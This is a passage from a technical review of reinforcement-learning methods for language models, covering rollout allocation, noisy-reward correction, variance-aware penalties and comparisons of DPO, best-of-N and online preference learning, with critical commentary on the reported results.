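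The length of a measured gradient includes its sampling error, which also grows with the spread of the rewards. The measurements therefore show that high-variance prompts influence the update more, but not that their gradients are more accurate.

After sampling a group of rollouts for each prompt, the filter ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps prompts from the top of the ranking until they account for 90% of the batch's total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, it keeps only the first two. In one experiment, it kept 3.2 of 8 prompts on average.

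The next table gives the highest success rate a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached during training, without and with the filter. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, FrozenLake is a navigation task on slippery ice, MetaMathQA is a set of math problems, and Countdown is an arithmetic game. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
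|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9% | 67.0 → 77.9% | 92.6 → 93.2% | 97.9 → 97.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3% | 66.8 → 68.9% | 90.8 → 93.6% | 95.7 → 97.3% |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1% | 70.9 → 67.9% | 91.2 → 92.4% | 95.7 → 97.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7% | 23.2 → 23.8% | 91.2 → 92.6% | 96.5 → 97.9% |

PPO gained the most on average. This would make sense if the filter mainly removes the critic's errors, since the other three algorithms have no critic.

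With the filter, PPO's success rate on Sokoban was 28.9% in one experiment but 23.6% and 38% in others in the paper, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In a separate test, the team sorted the prompts into quarters by reward variance at each step and trained on only one quarter. The success rate was 21.1% with the highest-variance quarter, 19.5% with the next, and about 11% with either of the lowest two.

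The filter saves time in the update, which made each Sokoban step 26% to 41% shorter. It does not reduce the number of rollouts per step, because it needs their rewards to rank the prompts.

Spreading the rollouts over more prompts gives some of the same benefit without a filter. With 128 rollouts per step, 8 prompts with 16 rollouts each gave a success rate of 15.6% without the filter and 23.6% with it. One rollout from each of 128 prompts also gave 23.6% without the filter. The best results combined more prompts with the filter, at 27.3% for 64 prompts and 27.4% for 32.

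The filter can hurt performance when all prompts have similar variance, because it then discards useful data. The team suggests checking for this in advance by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' variances by the mean variance. This ratio was above 1 in two Sokoban settings where the filter helped, and 0.33 in a FrozenLake setting where it lowered success by 5 points. Three settings are too few to establish a threshold.

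### When the variance is mostly error

Suppose a batch contains four prompts that the policy always fails and four that it solves half the time. With correct rewards, the reward variances are 0 and 0.25, and the 90% filter keeps the four useful prompts. If a verifier flips 20% of the rewards, the expected variances are 0.16 and 0.25. The filter then keeps seven of the eight prompts, including three that the policy always fails and can't learn from.

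The ranking can reverse when rewards are less reliable for some prompts than for others. A prompt that the policy solves 90% of the time has a reward variance of 0.09 with a perfect verifier. A prompt that it never solves has a reward variance of 0.16 if the verifier accepts a fifth of wrong answers. The filter ranks the second prompt higher, although all of its variance comes from verifier error.

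*RAGEN-2* reports a similar experiment with luck in place of scoring errors, increasing the chance that an agent on FrozenLake moves at random. The filter helped when that chance was 50% or lower, but its advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%, when reward differences mostly reflected luck.

Scoring each response twice, as suggested earlier, would not reveal errors that the reward model makes both times. For example, if a reward model gives long responses higher scores, its scores will have high variance on prompts where the policy's responses differ in length, and the filter will select those prompts.

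### Giving some prompts more rollouts

A filter discards rollouts after paying for them. The alternative is to decide how many rollouts each prompt should get before or during sampling.

Nguyen and colleagues do this in advance with a method called VIP. It predicts the policy's success rate $p$ on each prompt from recent results on similar prompts, then divides the budget to minimise the total gradient variance over the batch. For rewards of 1 and −1 and $n$ rollouts, the variance for one prompt is

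$$\text{RLOO: } \frac{4\sigma_Z^2\,p(1-p)}{n-1} \qquad\qquad \text{Dr. GRPO: } \frac{4\sigma_Z^2\,p(1-p)(n-1)}{n^2}$$

where $\sigma_Z^2$ is the variance of the length of a rollout's update direction, which the method assumes to be the same for all prompts. The formulas also assume that this length is unrelated to the reward.

For RLOO, the best allocation makes $n-1$ proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, within fixed limits, where $n$ is the number of rollouts for a prompt and $p$ is the policy's solve rate on it. If two prompts share 16 rollouts and the policy solves them 50% and 5% of the time, the first should get about 11 and the second about 5. This split lowers the total variance by 13% compared with eight each.

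The predictions and the allocation add only about 1% to training time. The team tested three models with two algorithms and two budgets, and measured accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. VIP raised the average accuracy per attempt in 19 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 3. The mean gain was about 2 points.

These results don't show how many rollouts VIP saves. Without it, accuracy averaged 7.9% with 8 rollouts per prompt and 7.4% with 16. If doubling the rollouts did not help, a 13% reduction in variance is unlikely to explain the gains. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so chance may account for some of the gains. Or VIP may help by changing which prompts the policy learns from most.

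Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group prompts by how often the policy has recently solved them and choose a number of rollouts for each group. If a share $q_b$ of the prompts falls in group $b$, and $v_b$ is the gradient variance of a single rollout there, the problem is to minimise

$$\sum_b q_b\,\frac{v_b}{n_b} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_b q_b\,n_b = \bar n$$

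where $\bar n$ is the average number of rollouts per prompt. One more rollout per prompt reduces a group's variance by about $v_b/n_b^2$, and the best allocation makes this reduction equal for all groups, so $n_b$ is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$. If half the prompts have nine times the variance of the other half and the average is four rollouts, they should get six and the others two. The total variance is then as low as with five rollouts for every prompt, a saving of 20%.

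With an average of four rollouts per prompt, the method raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by about 5 to 6 percentage points over GRPO on models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. But it sets the rollout numbers from each group's average training loss, not from a measured variance, so the gains don't directly confirm the square-root rule. The team also tested a method that keeps the rollout numbers unchanged and gives more weight to groups with high loss, and it produced gains of about 5 to 7 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from emphasising harder prompts rather than from a less noisy gradient.

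*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* introduces VIGOR, which allocates rollouts in rounds. It samples two rollouts for every prompt, keeps the half of the prompts with the highest reward variance, and samples four more rollouts for each. It repeats this step twice, each time keeping half of the remaining prompts and doubling the number of new rollouts per prompt. In the end, half the prompts have 2 rollouts, a quarter have 6, an eighth have 14 and an eighth have 30, for an average of 8. The update uses all of these rollouts. VIGOR favours prompts with high reward variance because they can have larger gradients, not to minimise a variance formula.

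VIGOR reached a target accuracy in mathematics with 2.3 times fewer rollouts than GRPO on Qwen2.5-3B, the largest saving among four models. It needed 33% fewer rollouts to match GRPO's final result on programming problems with Qwen3-8B. Its rollout time was close to GRPO's once batches were large enough to keep the hardware busy.

The differences in final accuracy are much smaller. The share of programming problems solved rose from 44.0% to 45.7%, averaged over three runs, and average mathematics scores rose by 0.5 to 1.3 points. When accuracy is improving slowly, a small lead can mean a large saving in rollouts, so the size of the saving depends heavily on the target accuracy.

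The paper's formula for the speed-up relies on the cube-root scaling law questioned earlier. It also assumes a distribution in which reward variance has no upper limit, but the variance of rewards of 1 and −1 cannot exceed 1.

VIGOR's first choice rests on only two rollouts, so it can easily be wrong. If the policy solves a prompt half the time, the two rewards will be equal half the time, and the prompt will then look useless. If 20% of rewards are flipped, a prompt that the policy never solves has a 32% chance of showing a reward difference, compared with 38% for one that it solves a tenth of the time, so the first round would barely distinguish between them. Neither VIP nor VIGOR has been shown to work with noisy rewards, and Nguyen and colleagues leave this to future work.

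### Averaging several scores

Scoring each rollout several times reduces the part of the error that differs between scores. Suppose each score is the true reward plus an error $c(y)$ common to all the scores of response $y$ and an independent error with standard deviation $\tau$. With $N$ rollouts and $k$ scores for each, the expected squared error of the gradient estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(V + \frac{\tau^2}{k}\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2\Big) + \big\|\mathbb{E}[c(y)\,s]\big\|^2$$

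where $s$ is a rollout's update direction and $V$ is the variance that would remain without the independent error. More scores reduce only the term with $\tau^2$, and more rollouts reduce everything inside the brackets. Neither affects the last term, which is the change that the common error makes to the average gradient.

In the earlier example with added noise of standard deviation 1, about 18 rollouts were needed with one score each. If the errors are independent, four scores per rollout reduce this to about 10 rollouts, but the total number of scores rises from 18 to 40. The extra scores are worthwhile if each takes less than about 0.4 times the compute of a rollout. A scalar reward model easily meets this condition because reading a response takes much less compute than generating one, but a judge that writes a long verdict may not.

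But the calculation assumes independent errors. A scalar reward model gives the same response the same score every time, and Afrin and Shihab's four models reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent models would.

### Correcting for known error rates

The formula that CleanRM uses to correct labels can also correct rewards during training. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems, keep the correct answers to half of them, and introduce errors into the rest by changing numbers or adding bugs. The reward model's verdicts on this set give estimates of its false positive rate $\delta_{FP}$ and false negative rate $\delta_{FN}$. The method then replaces each observed reward $\tilde r$, which is 0 or 1, with

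$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \delta_{FP}}{J}$$

where $J$ is Youden's index, so that $\hat r$ equals the correct reward on average.

This has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the mean cancels the shift and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of $1/J$. The method therefore also replaces the observed standard deviation with an estimate of the clean one, calculated by subtracting the variance due to errors. For small groups, the variance estimate can be negative. If a verifier that flips 20% of its verdicts accepts seven of eight answers, the estimated clean variance is about −0.1, and the algorithm has to use a small positive number instead.

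The table shows accuracy with Dr. GRPO. The first four rows are for GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, and the last two are for programming problems.

| Policy | Reward model | $J$ | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
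| Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The largest gains are 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. The correction also helped in every setting tested with Dr. GRPO when rewards were flipped artificially, so that the error rates were known exactly. For example, on GSM8K with 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 62.2% to 68.3%, compared with 74.3% when training on clean rewards.

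Why the correction helps is less clear. With Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group mean again cancels the shift, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. This is equivalent to keeping the original rewards but making the KL penalty $J$ times as strong and the learning rate $1/J$ times as high. The Adam optimiser largely cancels the change in learning rate. The gains may therefore come from the weaker penalty, which a developer could set without measuring any error rates.

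The correction increases the signal and the noise by the same factor, so it does not reduce the number of rollouts needed to estimate the gradient's direction. In the artificial tests, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with corrected noisy rewards and 65.7% with clean ones. The team suggests that the correction acts as regularisation, but a poorly chosen penalty in the clean run could also have caused the gap.

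The GRPO experiments also suggest how much results vary between runs. With one reward model, Qwen3-0.6B reached 76.5% accuracy without correction, 79.1% with the full correction, and 72.8% when the rewards were corrected but the standard deviation was not adjusted. The team takes the lowest score as confirmation that both parts of the correction are necessary. By the paper's own algebra, however, the partial correction gives the same advantages as no correction, so the 3.7-point difference between them probably comes from chance or implementation details. Four of the six gains in the table are smaller than that difference.

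The calibration set measures errors on altered answers, while the policy's own mistakes may be more convincing. The method also keeps the same two error rates as the policy changes and applies them to every question. If the true index on a question is $J_q$, the corrected gradient for Dr. GRPO is $J_q/J$ times the clean one. When a verifier rejects every answer to a question, $J_q$ is zero and the correction cannot restore the gradient. When it rejects the right answer but accepts a common wrong one, $J_q$ is negative, and dividing by $J$ strengthens the push in the wrong direction.

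This helps explain why GRPO variants meant to handle noise did not overcome wrong answer keys in Zhu and Kang's experiments. Letting error rates vary by question would address the problem, but estimating them requires trusted answers for each kind of question. El Mansouri and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Moving less where the reward is uncertain

Another option is to accept the errors and limit how far the policy moves in response to doubtful scores. Banerjee and colleagues change the KL penalty in PPO so that it depends on the uncertainty of each reward. The objective for a response becomes

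$$\hat r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\hat r$ is the average score from several reward models and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of their scores. In ordinary PPO, the comparison method, the factor in front of the logarithm is 1. Doubling a response's probability costs 0.35 points if its $\sigma^2$ is 0.5 and 2.8 points if it is 4.

The paper gives the best policy as proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\hat r/\beta\sigma^2)$, where $\beta$ is the overall strength of the penalty. This cannot be right in general, because adding a constant to every score would change the policy. The exact solution is

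$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two responses start with equal probability, their variances are 1 and 4, and $\beta = 1$. The less certain response has to score three points higher just to keep its share. If both score the same, its probability falls to 26%. An implementation that simply adds the penalty to the reward, as PPO usually does, would leave both at 50% in that case and only make the uncertain response slower to change.

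The team trained 80 policies with each method for each of seven combinations of policy and reward. The GPT-2 runs used the ten reward models with separate output layers described earlier. In the other runs, a prompted language model gave each text a range of scores, and training used a random score from that range. The true reward was a larger reward model's score in the GPT-2 runs and the middle of the range in the others.

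| Policy and source of reward | Mean true reward, PPO | Mean true reward, variance-aware | Worse than the starting model, PPO | Worse than the starting model, variance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten reward models | 0.31 | 0.34 | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.21 | 29.25 | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.09 | 33.06 | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-V3 | 45.97 | 45.98 | 18% | 6% |
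| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.37 | 28.36 | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.12 | 32.13 | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DeepSeek-V3 | 46.01 | 46.00 | 29% | 24% |

Average rewards did not differ significantly, but the variance-aware policies varied less and fell below the starting model less often. The paper reports all seven reductions in risk as significant, but with 80 policies per method, a standard test gives p-values of about 0.2 for the three differences of 5 to 7 points. The other four are too large to attribute to chance.

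The experiment does not establish that the uncertainty estimates were responsible, because a uniformly stronger penalty would also keep policies close to the starting model and make their results more alike. On RewardBench, the variance of the ten models' scores averaged between 4 and 6. If it was similar during training, the variance-aware penalty was several times stronger than the ordinary one. For the prompted models, a score range only 20 points wide gives a variance of 33.

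The advantage shrank when the allowed score range was narrowed from 1–100 to 1–10. The paper attributes this to smaller differences in uncertainty between responses, but a narrower range also weakens the penalty overall. A comparison with ordinary PPO at the same average penalty strength would separate the two explanations.

The ensemble's variance is also a poor measure of uncertainty about which response is better. Most of the ten models' disagreement was common to both responses in a pair, so the penalty constrains the policy even when the models agree on the ranking. The penalty also offers little protection against errors that all the models share.

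The comparison covers finished policies, so it does not measure how much the caution slows training. The equal averages also don't show that caution has no downside, because some of the ordinary PPO runs made little progress. When 48% of policies end up worse than the starting model, a stronger penalty has hardly any average improvement to reduce. The paper describes a trade-off, in which ordinary PPO may achieve higher rewards when the scores are accurate. For two responses with the same $\sigma^2$ and a given score gap, the final change in their log-odds is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$. Quadrupling the variance therefore cuts this change to a quarter, however many rollouts the developer adds.

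## How preference alignment methods differ in their need for samples and labels

A developer can use human comparisons to train a reward model, then fine-tune the policy against it with reinforcement learning. The developer can also use the reward model to select one of several responses to each prompt, with no further training of the policy. A third option is to skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons directly. These methods need different numbers of rollouts and labels, and the same labelling mistakes can affect them differently.

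| Method | Use of the comparisons | Responses sampled | Does the size of score gaps matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with a reward model | Train a reward model, which scores rollouts | Many during training, one per answer afterwards | Yes |
| Best-of-$N$ | Train a reward model, which picks an answer | None during training, $N$ per answer | No, only their order |
| DPO on fixed data | Train the policy directly | Only those in the dataset | Only through how often each response wins |
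| Online DPO | Train the policy directly, on pairs it has just written | At least two per label, throughout training | As for DPO |

### Best-of-N needs only the right order

*Best-of-$N$* samples $N$ responses from the policy and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method, however small the gaps between its scores. Such a model ranks any set of $N$ candidates correctly, so it picks the one with the highest true reward, and no other reward model can pick a better one from the same set. Because this holds for every set, the model is also optimal on average.

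In the earlier example with true rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2, policy-gradient training was initially 57 times as fast with Model B as with the perfectly accurate Model A, but best-of-$N$ gives better results with A. With best-of-2, the average true reward is 0.875 for A and 0.125 for B. With best-of-16, the averages are nearly equal, at 1.99 and 1.96, because the best response is almost always among the candidates and both models rank it first.

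Random label flips do not harm best-of-$N$ if there is enough data, because they preserve the order of the scores. However, they shrink the gaps between scores, which makes candidates easier to misrank when data is limited. Persistent errors matter more as $N$ grows, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a badly overrated one.

Best-of-$N$ avoids training rollouts but takes more computation for every answer. If the policy writes a good response 10% of the time, it needs 22 samples for a 90% chance of producing at least one. At 1%, it needs 230. Answering a million prompts with $N = 16$ takes 16 million responses, eight times as many as the GPT-2 sentiment run. Best-of-$N$ suits a developer who has few prompts to answer or wants to test a reward model before running reinforcement learning.

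### DPO builds the reward into the policy

DPO starts from the exact solution of the objective with a KL penalty. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only differences. This leaves a loss for the policy itself:

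$$-\log\sigma(u), \qquad u = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

Here $u$ is the score gap that the policy implies between the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$. Minimising this loss on a fixed dataset requires no rollouts or reward scores.

A preference label records only which response won, so DPO must infer the size of the reward gap from how often each response wins. A win rate of 73% implies a gap of 1, which at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the other by about 22,000. If each pair appears only once in the dataset, a slight preference gets the same label as a certain one, and the loss keeps falling as the policy widens the gap. How far the policy moves then depends on the length of training and the similarity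 between examples.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) builds on both RLHF and DPO and models label errors with a single noise rate $\eta$ below one half. If annotators flip each label with probability $\eta$, a response that should win with probability $p$ wins with probability $(1-\eta)p + \eta(1-p)$. At $\eta = 10\%$, no response wins more than 90% of the time, so no fitted reward gap can exceed $\log 9$, or about 2.2. In DPO, this limits how far the policy moves, much as a stronger KL penalty would. A reward model learns the same reduced gaps, but rescaling its scores before reinforcement learning partly restores them, and best-of-$N$ depends only on the ranking of the scores.

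The paper attributes label noise to cognitive errors and social biases, but a single noise rate describes biases poorly. A consistent bias can cause DPO to learn the wrong ranking of responses, just as it can with a reward model.

DPO has another weakness that doesn't depend on label errors. Because $u$ is a difference, training can lower the probability of both responses as long as the rejected one's falls by a larger factor. At $\beta = 0.1$, halving the chosen response's probability and cutting the rejected one's to a hundredth raises $u$ by 0.39. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may not be in the dataset.

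Online DPO repeatedly samples pairs of responses from the current policy, has them labelled, and updates the policy on them. The labels therefore cover the kinds of responses the policy now produces, but the method needs new labels throughout training. If a reward model supplies them, with the higher-scoring response marked as preferred, its persistent errors affect training again, and a score difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 3.

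### Does a separate reward model save labels?

With unlimited data and flexible enough models, DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward lead to the same policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyze what happens when one of the models is too limited.

If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the ideal behaviour, reinforcement learning does at least as well as DPO. It finds the best policy available, while DPO finds the one that best fits the comparisons, which may have a lower reward. If only the reward model is too limited, it loses information that DPO could have used, and DPO does at least as well. When both are limited, either method can do better.

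DPO also has to learn a harder function than a reward model does. A reward model scores a complete response, but the policy assigns a probability to the first token before the rest exists, so that probability must reflect how good the likely continuations are. Even if the true reward depends on a few simple features, that probability may depend on many.

Shi and colleagues turn this into a result about labels, using a task with two-token responses. The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the average squared error in the score gaps is

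$$\text{reward model: } O\!\left(\frac{k\log d}{n}\right), \qquad \text{DPO: } \Omega\!\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)$$

The first expression is an upper limit on the error and the second is a lower limit, both up to constants. The team cites an estimate that between 4.2% and 7.5% of the features matter in a real reward model. If the unknown constants are equal, the formulas give the reward model a 1.6- to 2.9-fold advantage with 4,096 features.

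The result is less practical than it looks for two reasons. The lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least on the order of $d^2$, which is about 17 million comparisons for 4,096 features. Achieving the reward model's rate also requires searching for the best small set of features, which is very slow in general. For a faster method, the paper guarantees only an error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is larger than $d/n$ at such values of $n$. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method to restrict the number of features.

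The experiments are small but give more direct evidence. The team trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on between 1,000 and 9,000 safety and helpfulness comparisons, once as a reward model and once with DPO, using three random seeds. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward model increasingly outperformed the reward implied by the DPO policy.

Separate runs compared online DPO with reinforcement learning when the policy, the reward model, or both were weakened by freezing some layers. Reinforcement learning did better with a weakened policy and the true reward. Online DPO did better with a weakened reward model, whether or not the policy was also weakened.

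The larger studies that Shi and colleagues cite also have mixed results. Reinforcement learning beat DPO in tests on Tulu 2 models with a good reward model, but DPO beat PPO in the original DPO experiments, where the reward model was a briefly trained GPT-2. The outcome depends heavily on the reward model's quality, so a result with one reward model may not hold with another.

### What controlled comparisons show

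Methods that use a reward model are hard to compare fairly with offline DPO, because the reward model gives them information that DPO lacks. *DDO-RM* (2026) notes this problem in its test of its own method against DPO, and recommends comparing with PPO instead, using the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares algorithms while controlling many other details. It trains Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems, using one codebase for every algorithm. SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO are versions of GRPO with different loss functions. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

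| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% |
| Supervised training on correct solutions | 34.0% | 54.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% |
| GSPO | 19.9% | 39.6% (after one epoch) |
| CISPO | 0.2% | 5.2% (after one epoch) |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points, with standard deviations of about 0.6 between runs. At 0.5 billion, SGRPO was slightly behind DPO, and the other two versions of GRPO did worse than DPO at both sizes. Supervised training also beat DPO on the larger model, so a method can outperform DPO without learning from the policy's own rollouts. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the five methods tested were within 0.54 points of one another, and SGRPO came fourth.

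Part of the difference on GSM8K comes from answer format. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% when answers had to follow the required format exactly and 62.9% when the scoring was more flexible. Li did not run reinforcement learning on the 3- or 7-billion-parameter models, where the ranking of the other methods changed sharply. For example, SimPO, a variant of DPO, was the worst of the five main methods at 1.5 billion parameters but the best of those tested at 7 billion.

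The study also compared DPO with 19 related methods, using five runs each, and none was significantly better. ORPO scored highest, 4.1 points above DPO, but the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Five runs can rule out very large gains but not modest ones.

Mathematical answers are easy to check, so these results don't show how the methods compare when the reward is learned or the human labels are unreliable. *Two Minds Better Than One* tested both PPO and DPO with flipped labels, but it used different flip rates for each and counted ties differently, so its results cannot show which method tolerates label errors better.

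### Collecting labels while the policy changes

The largest reported saving in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Google DeepMind, March 2026). Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. All four use a reward model and a policy-gradient update, but they differ in which responses they send for labelling and how soon they use the labels.

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Pair sent for labelling | Updates |
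|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Two random responses | After all labels are in |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | Two random responses | Retrained from the start each time |
| Online | Current policy | Random two of sixteen | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | Current policy | The two of sixteen on which an ensemble disagrees most | After every 64 labels |

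A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the choices. It scored both responses, converted the difference in scores to a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and drew the winner at random according to that probability. Training used up to 200,000 prompts, and the team measured win rates against the starting model on 1,000 other prompts.

For a pair of responses $Y$ and $Y'$, let $p$ be the reward model's estimate of the probability that $Y$ is preferred to $Y'$. The update multiplies the gradient of $Y$'s log-probability by $p - \tfrac12$, then does the same for $Y'$ with the roles reversed. A larger gap between the two scores strengthens the signal, but with diminishing effect. A gap of 1 gives a signal of 0.23, a gap of 3 gives 0.45, and the signal never exceeds 0.5. A penalty also keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent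 parameters.

With this update alone, online training improved at first and then collapsed. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided it, but both gave worse results than the team's solution, an *affirmative nudge*, which adds a small positive number $\epsilon$ to every signal. If $p = 0.73$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the signals become 0.24 and −0.22 instead of 0.23 and −0.23.

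The nudge slightly raises the probability of both responses. Without it, the two signals are equal and opposite, so the update, like DPO's, can lower the probability of both responses and shift it to text that the policy did not sample. The nudge may help because it counteracts this.

### Choosing the most informative pair

The information-directed algorithm adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. The networks all take the same internal state of the main model as input, and together they add less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each combines a fixed random network with a trained one, which helps keep the predictions different where data is scarce. For each of the 120 possible pairs among 16 responses, the algorithm calculates the variance of the 100 predicted win probabilities. It then sends the pair with the highest variance for labelling.

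The variance across the networks' predictions distinguishes uncertainty about which response is better from a near tie. If half of the 100 networks give a response a 90% chance of winning and half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16, and a label would help decide between the two predictions. If all 100 predict 50%, the variance is zero, and one more label would add little information because the networks already agree that either response is equally likely to win.

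In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral."

Using the variance of the win probability also cancels offsets common to both responses in a pair, which made up most of the disagreement among the ten Gemma reward models described earlier. An error that all 100 networks make still goes undetected, because it produces no disagreement.

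The information-directed algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate of offline training with 200,000. Online training without the ensemble also did much better than offline training, so pair selection explains only part of the tenfold reduction in labels. According to the paper, earlier work on active exploration reported two- to fivefold reductions on a narrower range of prompts.

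The new method uses 90% fewer labels than offline training, but only about 20% fewer rollouts by the following estimate. The earlier totals of 320,000 responses for the new method and 400,000 for offline training cover only the labelling stage. For every label, the new method also samples sixteen responses to another prompt and uses them only to update the policy, which brings its total to about 640,000. If offline training's policy batches also contain 64 prompts, it samples about 400,000 more responses during reinforcement learning, for a total of about 800,000.

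The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain, with a million labels matching a billion offline labels. This is an extrapolation. For each algorithm, the team fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, then extended the curves. The offline curve has to reach 5,000 times beyond the largest offline run. Growth from a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold gain at a million implies an exponent $b$ about 2.2 times as large for the new method. If the ratio were 1.8 instead, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

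The simulated judge also makes the task easier than real annotators would. Its choices are random in exactly the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and the same judge evaluates the final policy, so any bias in its preferences counts as correct. Real people may make more mistakes on the pairs where the ensemble's members disagree. The paper leaves out details needed to reproduce the results.

The team also tried to update the policy online without a reward model. Their best attempt improved somewhat on offline training but was not competitive with online training that used a reward model. One likely reason is that a reward model can score every response the policy writes, while a method without one learns only from labelled pairs. But the team developed its algorithms by trial and error, so this result doesn't rule out a better method.

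*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) also selects pairs to make good use of a limited number of labels, but it aims to improve the final policy rather than the accuracy of the reward model. These goals can differ because a label that ranks two poor responses makes the reward model more accurate but may have little effect on a policy that rarely generates either.

### When the policy never samples the best response

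Pair selection is limited to responses the policy has generated. If the best response is extremely rare, sixteen samples are unlikely to contain it. How much this reduces performance depends on the KL penalty.

Suppose a prompt has a common response and a rare one that scores one point higher, and the starting model gives the rare one with probability one in a million. The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies the odds of the rare response by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives the rare response only 2% of the time, and a policy that never gives it scores 0.002 points lower on the objective. With $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy gives it 99.8% of the time, and a policy that never gives it scores 0.31 points lower. In both cases, sampling from the starting model produces the rare response about once in a million attempts.

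A weaker penalty therefore makes rarer responses worth finding, and the number of samples needed to find them can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove this for online DPO. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a problem with only two responses on which every policy produced in the first

$$T = \tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

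rounds is likely to remain at least ⅛ of a point below the best achievable value. The bound is only 6 rounds at $\beta = 0.05$, but 134,000 at 0.01 and 36 billion at 0.005. The same argument applies to offline DPO and to versions that collect labels in large batches.

Sampling from the current policy doesn't solve the problem, because comparing the common response with itself provides no training signal to make the rare response more likely. A reward model might score the rare response correctly, but policy-gradient training uses that score only if the policy samples the response. The result is a worst case, however, and real policies can reach a rare response gradually by learning from related ones.

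### What exploration bonuses change

Xie and colleagues add a term to the DPO loss that encourages the policy to try something new. In each round, their method, XPO, samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, and has the pair labelled. The loss then includes

$$\alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

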